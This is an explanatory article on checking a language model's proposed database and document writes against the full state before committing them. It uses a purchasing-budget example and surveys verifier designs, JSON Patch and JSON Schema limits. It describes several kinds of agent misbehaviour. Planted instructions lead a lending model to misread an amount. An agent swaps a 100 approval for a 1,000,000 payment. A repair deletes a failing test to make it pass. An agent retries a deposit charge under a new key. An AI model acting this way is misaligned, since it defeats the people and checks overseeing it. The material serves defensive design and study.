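# Checking a language model's proposed updates against the full state before they are committed

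## Why a write proposed from a fragment must be checked against the whole state

Checking a proposed update before committing it lets a language model change stored data without being trusted to get the change right. The model proposes a write, and a separate program tries it on a copy of the data, inspects the result, and either commits the write or rejects it.

The need for this check is fairly new, arising because language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, now add rows to databases, edit shared documents, move workflow records from one stage to the next and keep notes for their own later use. Their changes often reach the data with very little checking. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) describes model-driven programs that send update statements straight to a database, often with no information about it except its schema, and that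 run code written for one task and then thrown away.

A model can take in only so much text at once (its context), and the data usually won't fit. So the system searches for the part that the current step seems to need and shows the model that part. Bai and Cai (2026), in *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates*, point out that such methods make reading manageable but don't determine whether a change that looks right in the fragment is still valid when applied to the whole state.

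The *full state* is everything the system holds that a write could make inconsistent, including the parts the system did not show the model. The *view* is the fragment that the system shows the model for one step. The model returns a *proposal*, a structured write that has no effect until the system commits it. The *verifier* is a component outside the model that applies the proposal to a copy of the full state, producing the *trial state*, and uses the result to accept or reject the proposal. The *commit* is the single step that makes an accepted proposal part of the full state.

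The verifier also needs something to check against, such as a schema, invariants or provenance. A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the data's permitted structure, types and local value ranges. For example, it might require an amount to be a positive number. An *invariant* is a condition that every committed state, or every permitted change of state, must satisfy, and it can relate data in distant parts of the state. *Provenance* is the record of where a value came from and what it was derived from.

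The full state often includes more than one database. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey systems whose behavior depends on what they stored in earlier sessions, which includes task ledgers, permissions, credentials and open commitments as well as ordinary memories. A bad write to any of these can cause harm much later. For example, a stored credential may keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire, and correcting the current prompt won't help because the error is already in the store.

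### A purchasing example

A department has a budget of 10,000. It has placed order A for 6,000 and order B for 2,500, which leaves 1,500. Someone now requests a piece of equipment and cites quote Q3 by number. The system shows a model the request and a list of vendor names, and asks it to draft order C.

| Item | In the full state | In the model's view |
|---|---|---|
| Request for new equipment | cites quote Q3 | the same text |
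| Budget | 10,000 | absent |
| Orders A and B | 6,000 and 2,500 | absent |
| Vendor V7 | active | name only |
| Vendor V9 | suspended | name only |
| Quote Q3 | 1,400 | number only, no amount |
| Phase of work | drafting; a manager approves later | absent |

The model proposes order C for 1,800, from vendor V9, with the status "approved".

The full state shows four problems with this purchase order: V9 is a suspended vendor, the price of 1,800 is 400 more than the quote, no manager gave the approval, and the order would bring the department's commitments to 10,300 against a budget of 10,000. The order looks ordinary when checked only against the view, because V9 is on the list, 1,800 is a believable price, and "approved" is a valid status for a purchase order.

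### What the view cannot settle

A more careful model could have noticed that it had no price and asked for one, which would have avoided some of this. But no amount of care would have fixed the problem with the vendor.

Imagine two versions of the department, identical except that V9 is active in one and suspended in the other. Suppose too that the proposal has the right amount and the right status, so that only the vendor is in doubt. The view is the same list of names in both versions, yet the order should go through in one and not in the other. *The Verification Gap in Networked Physical AI* (2026) puts the point formally. Let $\pi(w)$ be the reduced picture of a state $w$, and $a^*(w)$ the outcome that the state requires. If

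$$\pi(w_1) = \pi(w_2) \quad\text{but}\quad a^*(w_1) \neq a^*(w_2),$$

then any rule $g$ that looks only at the reduced picture gives $g(\pi(w_1)) = g(\pi(w_2))$, and so it is wrong in at least one of the two states. The proof takes one line and makes no assumption about how clever $g$ is.

That result is about the picture, though, and the same paper acknowledges that a richer picture could include the missing fields. For V9 alone, adding a status column would be enough. But the budget rule depends on every order the department has placed, and other rules will depend on other data. In a large system, context limits make it impossible to show the model everything, and confidentiality often rules it out too. For example, a step that drafts orders should not read salary records. Even a complete view goes out of date. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) represents the state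 the model read separately from the authoritative state immediately before execution, because the write has to be safe in the authoritative state.

Bai and Cai write that a fragment can leave out dependencies, schema, phase, references and permissions. References are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a model tidying up the vendor list proposes to delete V9. If an old invoice still refers to V9, the deletion would leave that invoice pointing to a missing record, and the model couldn't have detected the problem because the invoice wasn't in its fragment.

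The problem gets worse when several models work at once. If two of them are each shown that 1,500 remains, and each proposes an order for 1,000, either order fits alone but together they overshoot by 500. Database researchers call this write skew, and *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) applies the term to groups of agents (models that act through tools) in which each agent receives only the slice of the state that belongs to its role. Together, the agents can break a rule that spans several slices, even though no single agent working from its own slice could have broken it alone.

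### Neither malformed nor malicious

Two better-known problems look similar, but the usual defenses against them don't help much here. One is malformed output. A developer can force a model to produce text that fits a given grammar (constrained decoding) or run the finished text through a schema validator. Order C would pass because it has an amount, a vendor and a status, each of the right type. Bai and Cai note that controls like these apply only to the text the model generated. They don't establish that a value is correct, or that the step was allowed to use it.

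The other is malicious instruction, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks the model, but nobody attacked the purchasing department. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes another case without an attacker. A user asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, and the assistant shares everything in it, including a harmlessly named file that the personnel department had put there and restricted to its own staff and management. The user meant well and was allowed to use the tool, and a filter looking for hostile text would have found nothing. In the paper's tests, all five models broke rules that depended on facts hidden from them, each in at least 54 of 60 risky cases.

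A verifier can check the effect of a write without determining its cause. For example, it can detect that an order exceeds the budget whether the model guessed, misread the request or followed an attacker's instructions.

### Older versions of the problem

Database researchers faced this problem decades before language models. In a database, a view is a derived table that shows part of the underlying data. Reading a view is easy, but when a user edits one, the system has to work out the corresponding change to the underlying data. This is the *view-update problem*, which researchers studied intensively from the late 1970s.

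Foster, Greenwald and colleagues recast the problem as a question about programming languages in *Combinators for bi-directional tree transformations* (2005). The fuller 2007 journal version, which has the same title, opens with an address book that holds a phone number and a web address for each person. The view shows only names and phone numbers. A user changes Pat's number, deletes Chris and adds Jo. The system must then rebuild the full book from a view that lacks web addresses, so it copies Pat's from the original and gives Jo a default one.

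They call the pair of functions involved a *lens*. The function *get* extracts a view $a$ from the underlying data $c$. The function *putback* takes an edited view together with the original data and returns new data. A well-behaved lens obeys two laws, wherever its functions are defined:

$$\text{putback}(\text{get}(c),\, c) = c \qquad \text{(GetPut)}$$

$$\text{get}(\text{putback}(a,\, c)) = a \qquad \text{(PutGet)}$$

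GetPut means that putting back an unedited view changes nothing. PutGet means that whatever the user put into the view comes out again. *Putback* takes two arguments because the edited view alone isn't enough to rebuild the data.

These laws allow a *putback* function to change data that the view hides. Suppose the view has a slot for order C and hides orders A and B. The function could make room for 1,800 in C's slot by cutting order B to 2,200. This brings the total to exactly 10,000 and satisfies both laws, but no purchasing manager would want it. Bancilhon and Spyratos had proposed a stricter rule in 1981, which is to choose a *complement* that contains at least everything missing from the view and keep it unchanged. At most one change to the data can then reflect a given edit. For order C, that change would bring the total to 10,300, which exceeds the budget, so no acceptable translation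 exists.

In 1982, Dayal and Bernstein proposed letting such an update fail. Foster and colleagues note that a system that judges updates case by case needs the underlying database to tell whether it may allow a given one. They instead restricted the form of the view so that every edit respecting that form makes sense. This works well for address books, but it doesn't suit the budget, because whether 1,800 is acceptable depends on orders that the view leaves out. A verifier for model-written updates therefore follows Dayal and Bernstein, which requires access to the full state.

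The budget rule belongs to a second tradition, that of *integrity constraints*. Kalumin and Deshpande recall that these were part of the relational model, which represents data as tables, from the start. One of the rules set by Ted Codd, who devised the model, requires a database to store its constraints in its own catalog rather than leave them to application programs. But enforcing rules that span several tables takes a lot of computation, so programmers moved them into the applications. A model that writes directly to the database bypasses the applications and therefore the rules. Kalumin and Deshpande want the rules back in the database, though they concede that a standard layer through which every write must pass could also work.

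In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with one door and a guard who checks every request. Their principle of *complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, and it calls for skepticism about any shortcut that relies on remembering an earlier check. Their principle of *fail-safe defaults* refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a rule tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes tends to let something through unnoticed. They also remarked that a person can make an unauthorized change to information without ever seeing it, much as a model can when it writes from a fragment.

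Their guard checks who is making a request and what that person may access, but it doesn't add up the orders. An integrity constraint does, without checking who placed them or whether the price came from a quote or had no source. Model-written updates need both kinds of check, in a place where the model cannot skip them. *No Trace, No Claim* (2026), which concerns agents as database clients, similarly argues that prompts and agent code cannot enforce such guarantees by themselves.

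### What the verifier asks

Put together, these traditions leave the verifier with five questions about a proposal:

- **Well formed:** does it have the structure, types and local value ranges that the schema requires?
- **Consistent:** does every invariant hold once the verifier has applied the proposal to a copy of the full state?
- **Authorized:** may this step change these locations, in this way, at this phase of the work?
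- **Properly sourced:** does each value come from somewhere that the step may draw on and that actually supports it?
- **Still current:** do the facts on which the proposal relied still hold at the moment of the commit?

One "no" is enough to refuse the write. When the verifier can't tell, *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* lets the gate defer the decision to a person instead of committing or blocking the write.

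## How a proposed write is tried on a copy, then committed or rejected

The verifier first parses the proposed write. How much it can establish before trying the write on a copy depends on the format the model uses.

### The form of the write

| Form | What the model returns for order C | What the verifier can read before applying it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON Patch | an "add" operation at the new order's location | every location the write names, and the operation at each | positions in lists shift |
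| JSON Merge Patch | a fragment of the document containing the new order | the fields to change or delete | a change to a list replaces the whole list |
| Typed tool call | a call to `create_order` with a vendor and an amount | the intended action and its arguments | the tool's code determines which locations change |
| SQL | an `INSERT` statement | the table and columns | for updates and deletions, the affected rows depend on the data |
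| Whole-document rewrite | the entire purchasing record with order C in it | nothing about the change until it compares old and new | an omission looks like a deletion |

JSON is a text format that represents data as objects, which hold named fields, and arrays, which are ordered lists. JSON Patch, which Bryan and Nottingham specified in 2013, is a format for changing such data. A *patch* is a proposal written as a list of operations on named locations, and JSON Patch has six of them:

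- `add` puts a value at a location. In an array it inserts the value and moves the later items up by one.
- `remove` deletes the value at a location.
- `replace` overwrites a value that already exists.
- `move` takes a value from one location and puts it at another.
- `copy` does the same but leaves the original in place.
- `test` compares the value at a location with an expected value, and the whole patch fails if they differ.

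The locations are JSON Pointer paths. In `/vendors/V9/status`, each slash goes one level deeper into the document. Array items have numbers that start from zero, and a hyphen stands for the position after the last item. Order C could look like this:

```json
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/request/quote", "value": "Q3"},
  {"op": "add", "path": "/orders/C",
   "value": {"vendor": "V9", "amount": 1800, "status": "approved"}}
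]
```

The first operation makes the patch fail if the request no longer cites quote Q3. The second creates the order.

The `add` operation overwrites an object field that already exists, so its name is a little misleading. A patch that adds an order at `/orders/A` would therefore overwrite the existing order for 6,000. The `test` operation can't prevent this, because it can confirm that a location holds a particular value but not that the location is empty. If a step may only create new orders, the verifier has to check that the location is empty.

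Patches to arrays can fail in a different way, by changing the wrong item. The patch above identifies orders by letter, but many systems would store them in an array, with A at position 0 and B at position 1. Suppose a model reads that array and writes to `/orders/1/amount` to correct order B. Before the patch arrives, someone cancels A and someone else places order D. Now B is at position 0 and D at position 1, so the patch changes the amount of D. The structural checks all pass because D has an amount too.

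This can also happen within a single patch. Removing `/orders/0` and then `/orders/1` from a list of three orders deletes the first and the third. If the view leaves out some items, the positions the model counts may not match those in the full state.

Filing items under stable identifiers avoids the problem. Otherwise, the patch can `test` the item's identifier immediately before writing to it. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which several model-driven workers edit one shared JSON document. The system shows them large collections as summaries with stable handles.

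JSON Merge Patch is more compact. The model returns only the fields to be changed, laid out as they are in the document, and a null value deletes a field. But the format can't edit part of an array, so adding one item means sending the entire new list. A model given only the request would send a list containing only order C, which would delete A and B. The budget check would then pass easily, because total commitments would have dropped to 1,800. A whole-document rewrite has this weakness throughout the document, since the verifier can't tell whether a missing order was deleted on purpose or was never in the model's input.

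With a typed tool call, the model supplies arguments to a function that a developer wrote. If `create_order` accepts a vendor and an amount but no status, the model can't mark the order as approved. But the call doesn't show which locations the function will change. Statements in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases, don't always show this either. A statement that raises every order from V9 by ten percent might change one row or a thousand. In both cases, the verifier can run the write on the copy, compare the data before and after, and work from the list of differences.

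### The acceptance rule

PatchBoard sets out its decision as a formula. At the start of a task, a planning model called the Architect writes a blueprint containing the schema, the workflow rules and a contract for each worker. From then on an ordinary program, the kernel, decides which patches to commit. Let $S_t$ be the full state at step $t$, $a$ a worker and $\Delta_t^a$ the patch it proposes. The trial state is

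$$\hat{S}_{t+1} = \text{Apply}(S_t, \Delta_t^a),$$

and the kernel accepts the patch when all five of these terms are true:

$$\text{Accept}_t^a = \text{Syntax}(\Delta_t^a) \land \text{Auth}(\Delta_t^a, W_a) \land (\hat{S}_{t+1} \neq \bot) \land \text{Valid}_\Sigma(\hat{S}_{t+1}) \land \text{Inv}_B(S_t, \Delta_t^a, \hat{S}_{t+1})$$

The **syntax** check requires that the patch parse and use only permitted operations. Workers may add, replace and test. Removal is off by default and can be enabled only for privileged roles.

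**Auth** requires the contract $W_a$ to cover every path the patch writes to. A step's *write region* is the set of locations it may change. In one of the paper's examples, an extractor may append draft claims, but only a verifying worker may replace a claim's status field.

In the third term, $\bot$ means the application failed, for example because a `test` found the wrong value or a `replace` named a field that doesn't exist.

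**Valid** requires that the trial state fits the schema $\Sigma$.

**Inv** requires the invariants registered by the blueprint $B$ to hold. It takes the old state and the patch as well as the trial state, so it can restrict changes to the state as well as the resulting state. The list that lost orders A and B would satisfy the budget rule but fail a rule that no order may disappear during drafting.

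Order C passes the syntax check, applies cleanly and fits the schema. A drafting step may create orders, so it may write to `/orders/C`, but the value it writes there contains the forbidden status "approved". An authorization check that compared only the path would accept the patch. The verifier has to expand the value into the locations it fills, including `/orders/C/status`, or apply an invariant that new orders start as drafts.

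The suspended vendor and the total of 10,300 each break an invariant, provided someone wrote one for that case. The excess of 400 over the quote is harder to catch because the formula has no term for where a value came from. It catches a wrong price only if an invariant compares each order with its quote. The formula also has no separate term for freshness, which is checked through the `test` operations that the workers include in their patches.

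### Working on a trial state

The kernel evaluates the first two terms first because they require only the patch and the contract. The other terms depend on the result of the write. For order C, the verifier must add 1,800 to the orders already in the state to get 10,300, a number that isn't in the patch.

Another reason to apply the whole patch before checking it is that the validity of one operation can depend on the others. Suppose a patch deletes vendor V9 and then changes an old invoice that refers to V9 so that it refers to V7. If the verifier checked after each operation, it would reject this valid patch, because the deletion leaves the invoice pointing at a missing record. Checking the state after the whole patch also catches operations that are harmless separately but break a rule together.

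*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) applies the same method to a robot's record of its surroundings. The program validates the existing record, the update and the resulting record, and it never returns a partial update. It does not remove an object while any stored relation still refers to it. This rule would have protected the invoice.

Li's program copies the entire record before each update. This is simple and safe, but wasteful when the state is large and the change is small. Such repeated work adds up quickly. The program also re-verifies its entire log before adding each entry, and writing 500 updates one at a time took almost 52 seconds.

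A copy-on-write overlay avoids most of the copying. The verifier leaves the full state in place and keeps a small table of changed locations. When a check reads a location, the verifier looks in the table first and goes to the full state only if it finds nothing there. For order C, the table holds one order. A deleted item needs a marker in the table so that checks don't read its old value from the full state. To reject the proposal, the verifier discards the table. A database transaction similarly lets a program make a change, inspect the result and then roll it back.

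The overlay doesn't reduce the work of checking. The system still has to read every order to add them up, unless it keeps a running total. The underlying data also has to stay fixed while the checks run, or the trial state will mix values from different moments.

Once the verifier accepts a write, the system must commit all of its changes or none of them. Suppose the department also stores its remaining budget as a field. A correct order for 1,400 then takes two changes: adding the order and lowering the remaining budget from 1,500 to 100. If the system crashes between them, the order exists but the budget still shows 1,500, and the next purchase can spend that money again. The verifier never checked this state, because the trial state it approved contained both changes.

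*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026), a system for checking workflow changes that models propose, puts the whole commit into one database transaction. The transaction locks the affected records in sorted order, which stops two writers from each holding a record that the other needs. It then confirms the records' version numbers and checks again that everything the proposal depends on is still in effect. Finally, it appends the new records, updates the current state and queues any outgoing messages.

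### After a refusal

A rejected patch leaves the full state unchanged, but it should still be logged. PatchBoard records the patch, the stage at which it failed and the reason. It also records a hash of the view (a short fingerprint computed from the data), so that an auditor can trace a bad patch back to the data the worker was given.

The worker's next view includes the reasons for recent rejections. In one logged run, the task was to put a clean apple on the dining table, and a worker proposed placing the apple before the robot had moved to the table. A checking worker marked the action as inadmissible. The kernel logged the rejected action and committed the repair hint as a separate update. On the next attempt, the robot went to the table first.

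Specific reasons are more useful to a model than a bare refusal. One of Mnemosyne's is `repair_radius_exceeded:2>1`, meaning a repair touched two steps when the limit was one. But a specific reason can reveal data that the view withheld. If the verifier replies that order C exceeds the budget by 300, it reveals something about the department's finances to the drafting step, and proposing different amounts could reveal more. When a step isn't allowed to read the budget, the verifier may have to return a vaguer message and keep the details in the log.

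Retries also need a limit, because a model can keep sending the same bad patch, or switch a field back and forth with patches that are each valid. PatchBoard counts consecutive invalid patches and edits that change nothing, and it compares hashes of recent states to detect short cycles. When a count reaches its threshold (Zhang and colleagues tried two and four), the kernel can order a retry or a repair, switch to another worker, shrink the view or halt. In a test, PatchBoard stopped 96% of 200 injected loops.

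### Admission in a fixed order

Mnemosyne checks more than PatchBoard does, partly because it also handles repairs to work already under way. It keeps a log to which it only ever appends, and it computes the current state by replaying the entries that are still in effect, leaving out those that a later entry cancelled or replaced. Its verifier takes each proposal through eight steps:

1. Parse the proposal and reject it if it is malformed.
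2. Check which customer and record it concerns, its idempotency key (a label that identifies repeated attempts at the same operation), and its declared *conflict scope*, the area in which it could clash with other proposals.
3. Read the current state and the retained evidence, ignoring anything from rejected proposals.
4. Apply the rules on permitted transitions, policy, outdated assumptions, dependencies and cancellations.
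5. If the proposal is a repair, require either that it fixes the underlying failure or that the evidence of the failure survives.
6. If a stored obligation has come due, commit only the fact that it is due, and send any remedy through the same checks as a new proposal.
7. Put proposals with overlapping scopes in order, or reject them.
8. Commit everything in one step, or record the reason for refusing.

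The fifth step rejects repairs that hide a problem instead of fixing it, which ordinary validation rarely checks for. For example, a model could clear a failing software test by deleting it, or silence an alert without fixing its cause. In one benchmark, Chang and Geng offered repairs of this kind to three systems. A naive repair agent and a workflow system without this rule each committed 20 of them. Mnemosyne committed none and still accepted all eight valid repairs.

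Chang and Geng also prove by induction that the quality of the committed data doesn't depend on the quality of the model. The log starts out valid, and only the verifier can add to it. The verifier adds only entries that satisfy the declared rules $\mathcal{C}$, so if the log is valid after $k$ entries, it is valid after $k+1$. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or honest.

They admit that this is simple once one trusts the gate, and it depends mostly on the assumptions. Every write must pass through the verifier, which they enforce through code design and regression tests, without a machine-checked proof. Also, "valid" means only that an entry satisfies $\mathcal{C}$, so if nobody wrote a rule against suspended vendors, order C's suspended vendor causes no violation.

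Chang and Geng's experiments mostly test whether the implementation matches the design. In nine benchmarks, deliberately permissive comparison systems committed the violations and Mnemosyne committed none. A more realistic comparison used Temporal, an existing engine for running multi-step workflows. With conventional checks added, Temporal committed one valid change and three that were well formed but wrong, including a plan based on outdated facts. Adding Mnemosyne's checks blocked those three and kept the valid one. This comparison covers only four cases. Chang and Geng don't count the result as a defect in Temporal, because the missing checks are the application's responsibility.

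They also collected 80 proposals from four sets of live model responses, and none led to an invalid commit. Of the 40 made in the middle of a disrupted job, the verifier accepted 24 and rejected 16, so these models would have been a poor choice to run unsupervised. Checking reduced throughput by only 5.2% to 6.6%. Growth of the log reduced it far more. With checking, throughput fell from about 2,970 operations per second in the 1,000-operation run to 555 in the 10,000-operation run, and the version without checks slowed similarly.

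### Writes that arrive twice

Suppose the verifier commits a corrected order C for 1,400 and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The program that sent the order can't distinguish this from a failed commit, so it sends the order again. If each order gets a new letter on arrival, the department now has two orders for 1,400.

An *idempotency key* prevents a repeated attempt from creating a duplicate record. The sender attaches the same key to every attempt at one operation, and the database allows no two committed records to share a key. When the second attempt arrives, Mnemosyne returns the existing record.

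Choosing the key is the difficult part. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a rounded timestamp. If a retry falls into the next time interval, or the model phrases a description differently the second time, the key changes and the duplicate goes through. Two genuine orders for the same item within one interval would get the same key, and the system would drop the second.

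Chang and Geng tie the key to the obligation instead. In their example, an agent tries to charge a hotel deposit of 250 a second time by giving the payment provider a new key. The verifier rejects the charge or sends it for reconciliation, because both charges are for the same deposit on the same booking. For order C, a key built from the equipment request would be safer than one built from the text of the order.

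### Effects outside the state

Everything so far relies on being able to discard a failed trial, which isn't possible with an email or a bank transfer. If committing order C also sends it to the vendor, the verifier can try the database change on a copy, but not the sending.

One solution is to delay the effect until after the decision. The commit writes the order and an instruction to send it in the same transaction, and a separate program carries out the instruction later. Developers call the store of pending instructions an *outbox*. A rejected order leaves nothing in the outbox, so the program never sends it to the vendor.

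Even with an outbox, the vendor may receive the order more than once, because the sending program can crash after sending the order but before recording that it did, and then send it again on restart. The vendor then has to recognize the duplicate by its idempotency key. Mnemosyne has an outbox with such keys, but Chang and Geng didn't test what happens when sending fails, a confirmation arrives late or the provider receives a duplicate.

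If the effect has already happened and turns out to be wrong, the system can *compensate* by performing another action that offsets the first, such as refunding a payment. Database researchers developed this idea in the 1980s for long jobs, which they called *sagas*, that can't hold a single transaction open. In Mnemosyne, a compensation is a new proposal that must pass the same checks, and the original entry stays in the log. The verifier rejects a compensation that would leave something else depending on the cancelled item. For example, it would not cancel order B while a delivery booking for B was still active. The system undoes related steps in reverse order of dependency. Some effects, such as sending an email, have no good compensation, because a correction can't make the recipient forget the original.

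The remaining option after an unclear response is for the system to read the outside data back and check whether the effect took place. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper around tool calls that does this. They consider four kinds of failure: a timeout after the request has gone out, an update that takes time to become visible, a request that is only partly carried out, and a clash with someone else's change. The wrapper waits, then reads the relevant data. If the effect is there, it reports success. If the effect is absent, it sends the request again with the same key. If it can't tell, it waits and checks again, up to a limit.

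They tested the wrapper in a simulation with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model. One task was to create and activate a customer record and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. Each combination of task, failure rate and method had 25 runs, for 300 in total. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicated action.

| Task | Failure rate | Retry without looking | Look before retrying |
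|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | high | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | high | 76% | 20% |

The reduction appears in every setting, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper claims. The paper describes the reduction as significant in every setting, but the p-values in its table for the customer task at low and medium failure rates are 0.0502 and 0.0622, both just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison method was also instructed to omit idempotency keys, so the main experiment can't separate the benefit of checking the state from the benefit of the keys.

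Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100% at the high failure rate, but a fifth of the successful runs contained a duplicated action, so the success measure evidently allowed duplicates. In a smaller, separate experiment, duplicates occurred in about 20% of runs when the wrapper read back the state and never retried, against 28% when it retried after reading. If the data it reads is out of date, the wrapper can also miss an existing order, treat the first request as failed and send another.

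### Recording the decision before the effect

Holding an effect back is more useful if the system can later show why it allowed the effect. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) requires the proposal, the decision and any outside approval to be safely logged before the effect happens. The log is signed, and each entry depends on a fingerprint of the one before it, so an auditor who has the log and one public key can detect alterations and recompute every decision without running the model again.

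Janus enforces this in two ways, one much stronger than the other. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, Janus sits between the model and the tool and holds each call until the decision, so a refused call never reaches the tool. With Janus's programming library, the client program requests permission and then performs the action itself, so a client that ignored a refusal could still make the payment. All of Arslan's results with a real model use the library.

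The experiment simulated a lending desk with 50 invented loan applications and a limit of 5,000 euros per loan. A model extracted the details of each application and then recommended whether to approve it. Arslan fed the same recorded model outputs to versions of the desk with and without Janus, so the model's randomness couldn't explain any difference in the results.

| Condition | Loans declared over the limit that the plain version paid | The same with Janus |
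|---|---|---|
| Limit stated in the model's prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Limit removed from the prompt, along with the currency unit | 3 | 0 |
| Limit removed, unit restored | 6 | 0 |
| Every application approved, first set of extracted details | 20 | 0 |
| Every application approved, second set | 21 | 0 |

The first row weakens the case for Janus, as Arslan acknowledges. The model followed the rule when the prompt contained it, even in the ten applications with planted instructions. The second row is unreliable because the deleted sentence was also the only one stating that amounts were in cents, so the model misread the amounts and rejected ordinary loans. In the third row, the model approved six loans over the limit, three of them without any planted instruction. The model made only one decision per application, so these six approvals don't give a reliable rate.

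The zeros in the right-hand column don't show much on their own, since a three-line check on the amount would have produced the same refusals in the plain version. Janus adds a record of each refusal and its inputs.

In the runs that approved everything, Janus also paid seven loans whose stated amount didn't match the application, four from the first set of details and three from the second. In one, a planted instruction had led the model to extract 4,000 euros from a request for 40,000, so the check compared 4,000 with 5,000 and let the loan through. Order C has the same weakness if the model supplies both the price and the figure the verifier compares it with.

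Arslan tested compensation by making the final notice fail after five loans had gone out, and all five ended with a refund. To test crashes, he killed the coordinating program at 144 points within one process and at 81 points through the full service. The program recovered to the same outcome each time. But the proxy that holds tool calls doesn't pass the idempotency key to the tool, so a crash during delivery can still make a call run twice.

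While designing the lending experiment, Arslan found a serious defect in Janus. The system tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step instead of to the content of the proposal. An agent could request approval for a payment of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while the request was pending, and then use the approval for the larger sum. The audit recomputed every decision and found nothing wrong, because each log entry was valid on its own.

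In the purchasing department, this would let a manager approve order C at the quoted 1,400 while the system committed it at 1,800. Janus now locks the proposal's content when it requests approval and rejects any later decision about different content. Further review found five ways around the first version of this fix, including an approval logged before anyone had requested it.

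## What schema validation can and cannot check

To decide whether a write is well formed, the verifier needs a schema. For JSON data, developers usually write it in JSON Schema, whose current version is draft 2020-12. A schema in this language is itself a JSON document, made up of keywords that each set a condition. Here is a small one for a purchase order:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
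    "vendor": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^V[0-9]+$"},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 10000},
    "status": {"enum": ["draft", "approved", "cancelled"]},
    "cancel_reason": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["vendor", "amount", "status"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "if": {"properties": {"status": {"const": "cancelled"}}},
  "then": {"required": ["cancel_reason"]}
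}
```

The vendor must be a V followed by digits, the amount must be a number above 0 and no more than 10,000, and the status must be one of three words. The conditions under `properties` apply only to fields that are present, so without the `required` line, an order with no amount would pass. The `additionalProperties` line forbids any field that the schema doesn't list, which catches misspelled names. The last two lines require a reason when an order is cancelled.

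Here are three versions of order C, each with one fault:

| Vendor | Amount | Status | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V7 | "1400" | draft | fails | the amount is text, not a number |
| V7 | 1800 | draft | passes | total commitments would reach 10,300 |
| V9 | 1400 | draft | passes | the vendor is suspended |

The validator rejects only the version with an active vendor and a price in quotation marks. This is correct, because a program that adds up the orders needs numeric prices. But the other two versions would do more harm, and they pass because the validator has access only to the order and the schema.

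A developer could generate a new schema for every step, with the active vendors as the permitted values and the remaining budget of 1,500 as the maximum order amount. That would block both bad orders. But if the schema goes into the model's prompt, it exposes a budget figure to the drafting step, which may not be allowed to read it. The limit also goes out of date as soon as somebody else places an order. And a patch that adds two orders of 1,000 each would still pass, because the maximum applies to each order separately.

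### Rules that the language expresses badly or not at all

Giving the validator the whole purchasing record is of limited help because JSON Schema has few ways to relate one part of a document to another.

| Rule | Nearest keyword | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor must exist and be active | `enum` | it lists fixed values and can't look them up in the vendor records |
| No two orders share a number | `uniqueItems` | it compares whole items, so two orders numbered C with different amounts count as different |
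| All orders together stay within 10,000 | `maximum` | it limits one value, and no keyword adds values up |
| An approved order may not return to draft | `enum` | "draft" is a permitted status, and the validator has no earlier version to compare |

The `$ref` keyword points to another part of the schema, not to another record, so it does not solve the vendor problem.

Some of these rules have partial workarounds. Storing orders in an object under their numbers, as the purchasing example does, allows only one order per number. In an array, a developer can combine `contains` with `maxContains` to allow at most one order numbered C, but needs a separate rule for every number. For a single record, the developer could also put the old and new versions in one document and write a conditional rule for each forbidden change of status. That works for a short list of statuses, but not for a rule that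 an amount must stay the same, because no keyword compares two values in the data. The verifier has to check rules like these as invariants, using ordinary code or database constraints.

### Constrained decoding, output validation and trial-state validation

A system can apply a schema while the model is writing, when it has finished, or after the verifier has made the proposed update to a copy of the state. Developers often call all three schema validation, but each establishes something different.

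*Constrained decoding* applies the schema while the model is writing. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, a program called an engine blocks every token that could not lead to text that fits the schema. If the schema requires the amount to be a number, the engine blocks a quotation mark after `"amount":`, so the model can't write the amount as text.

In *output validation*, after the model has finished, an ordinary program parses the text and tests it against the schema. This needs no access to the model's token probabilities, so it works with any model.

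*Trial-state validation* runs the same kind of program on the document that results from applying the proposal. If the proposal is a patch, this can give a different answer from validating the model's output. Take this patch:

```json
[{"op": "replace", "path": "/orders/B/status", "value": "cancelled"}]
```

Suppose a model proposes a JSON Patch that changes order B's status to "cancelled", and the document's schema requires every cancelled order to have a `cancel_reason`. A schema for patches would accept this patch, both during generation and afterwards, because it is a correct JSON Patch and "cancelled" is a permitted status. But order B has no `cancel_reason`, so the patched document breaks the conditional rule. The same patch would have produced a valid document if order B already had a reason, so the verifier has to apply the patch to determine whether the result is valid. The model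 can fix the problem by adding an operation that supplies the reason.

A general schema for patches also cannot check that a new value has the right type for its path, because JSON Patch allows any JSON value in an operation. It would accept a patch that replaces the number in order B's amount with the text "2500". A developer can write a stricter schema that pairs each path with the right type, but that schema repeats much of the document's own schema.

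If the stored data already contains an error, such as an old order with no status, validating the whole trial state makes every proposal fail until somebody repairs the error. The verifier could instead compare the errors before and after the write and reject only proposals that add new ones, but then the old error stays.

### What the engines leave out

Constrained decoding avoids many failed attempts, but the later checks are still needed, partly because engines support only part of JSON Schema. The order schema above would cause problems with two of the main providers.

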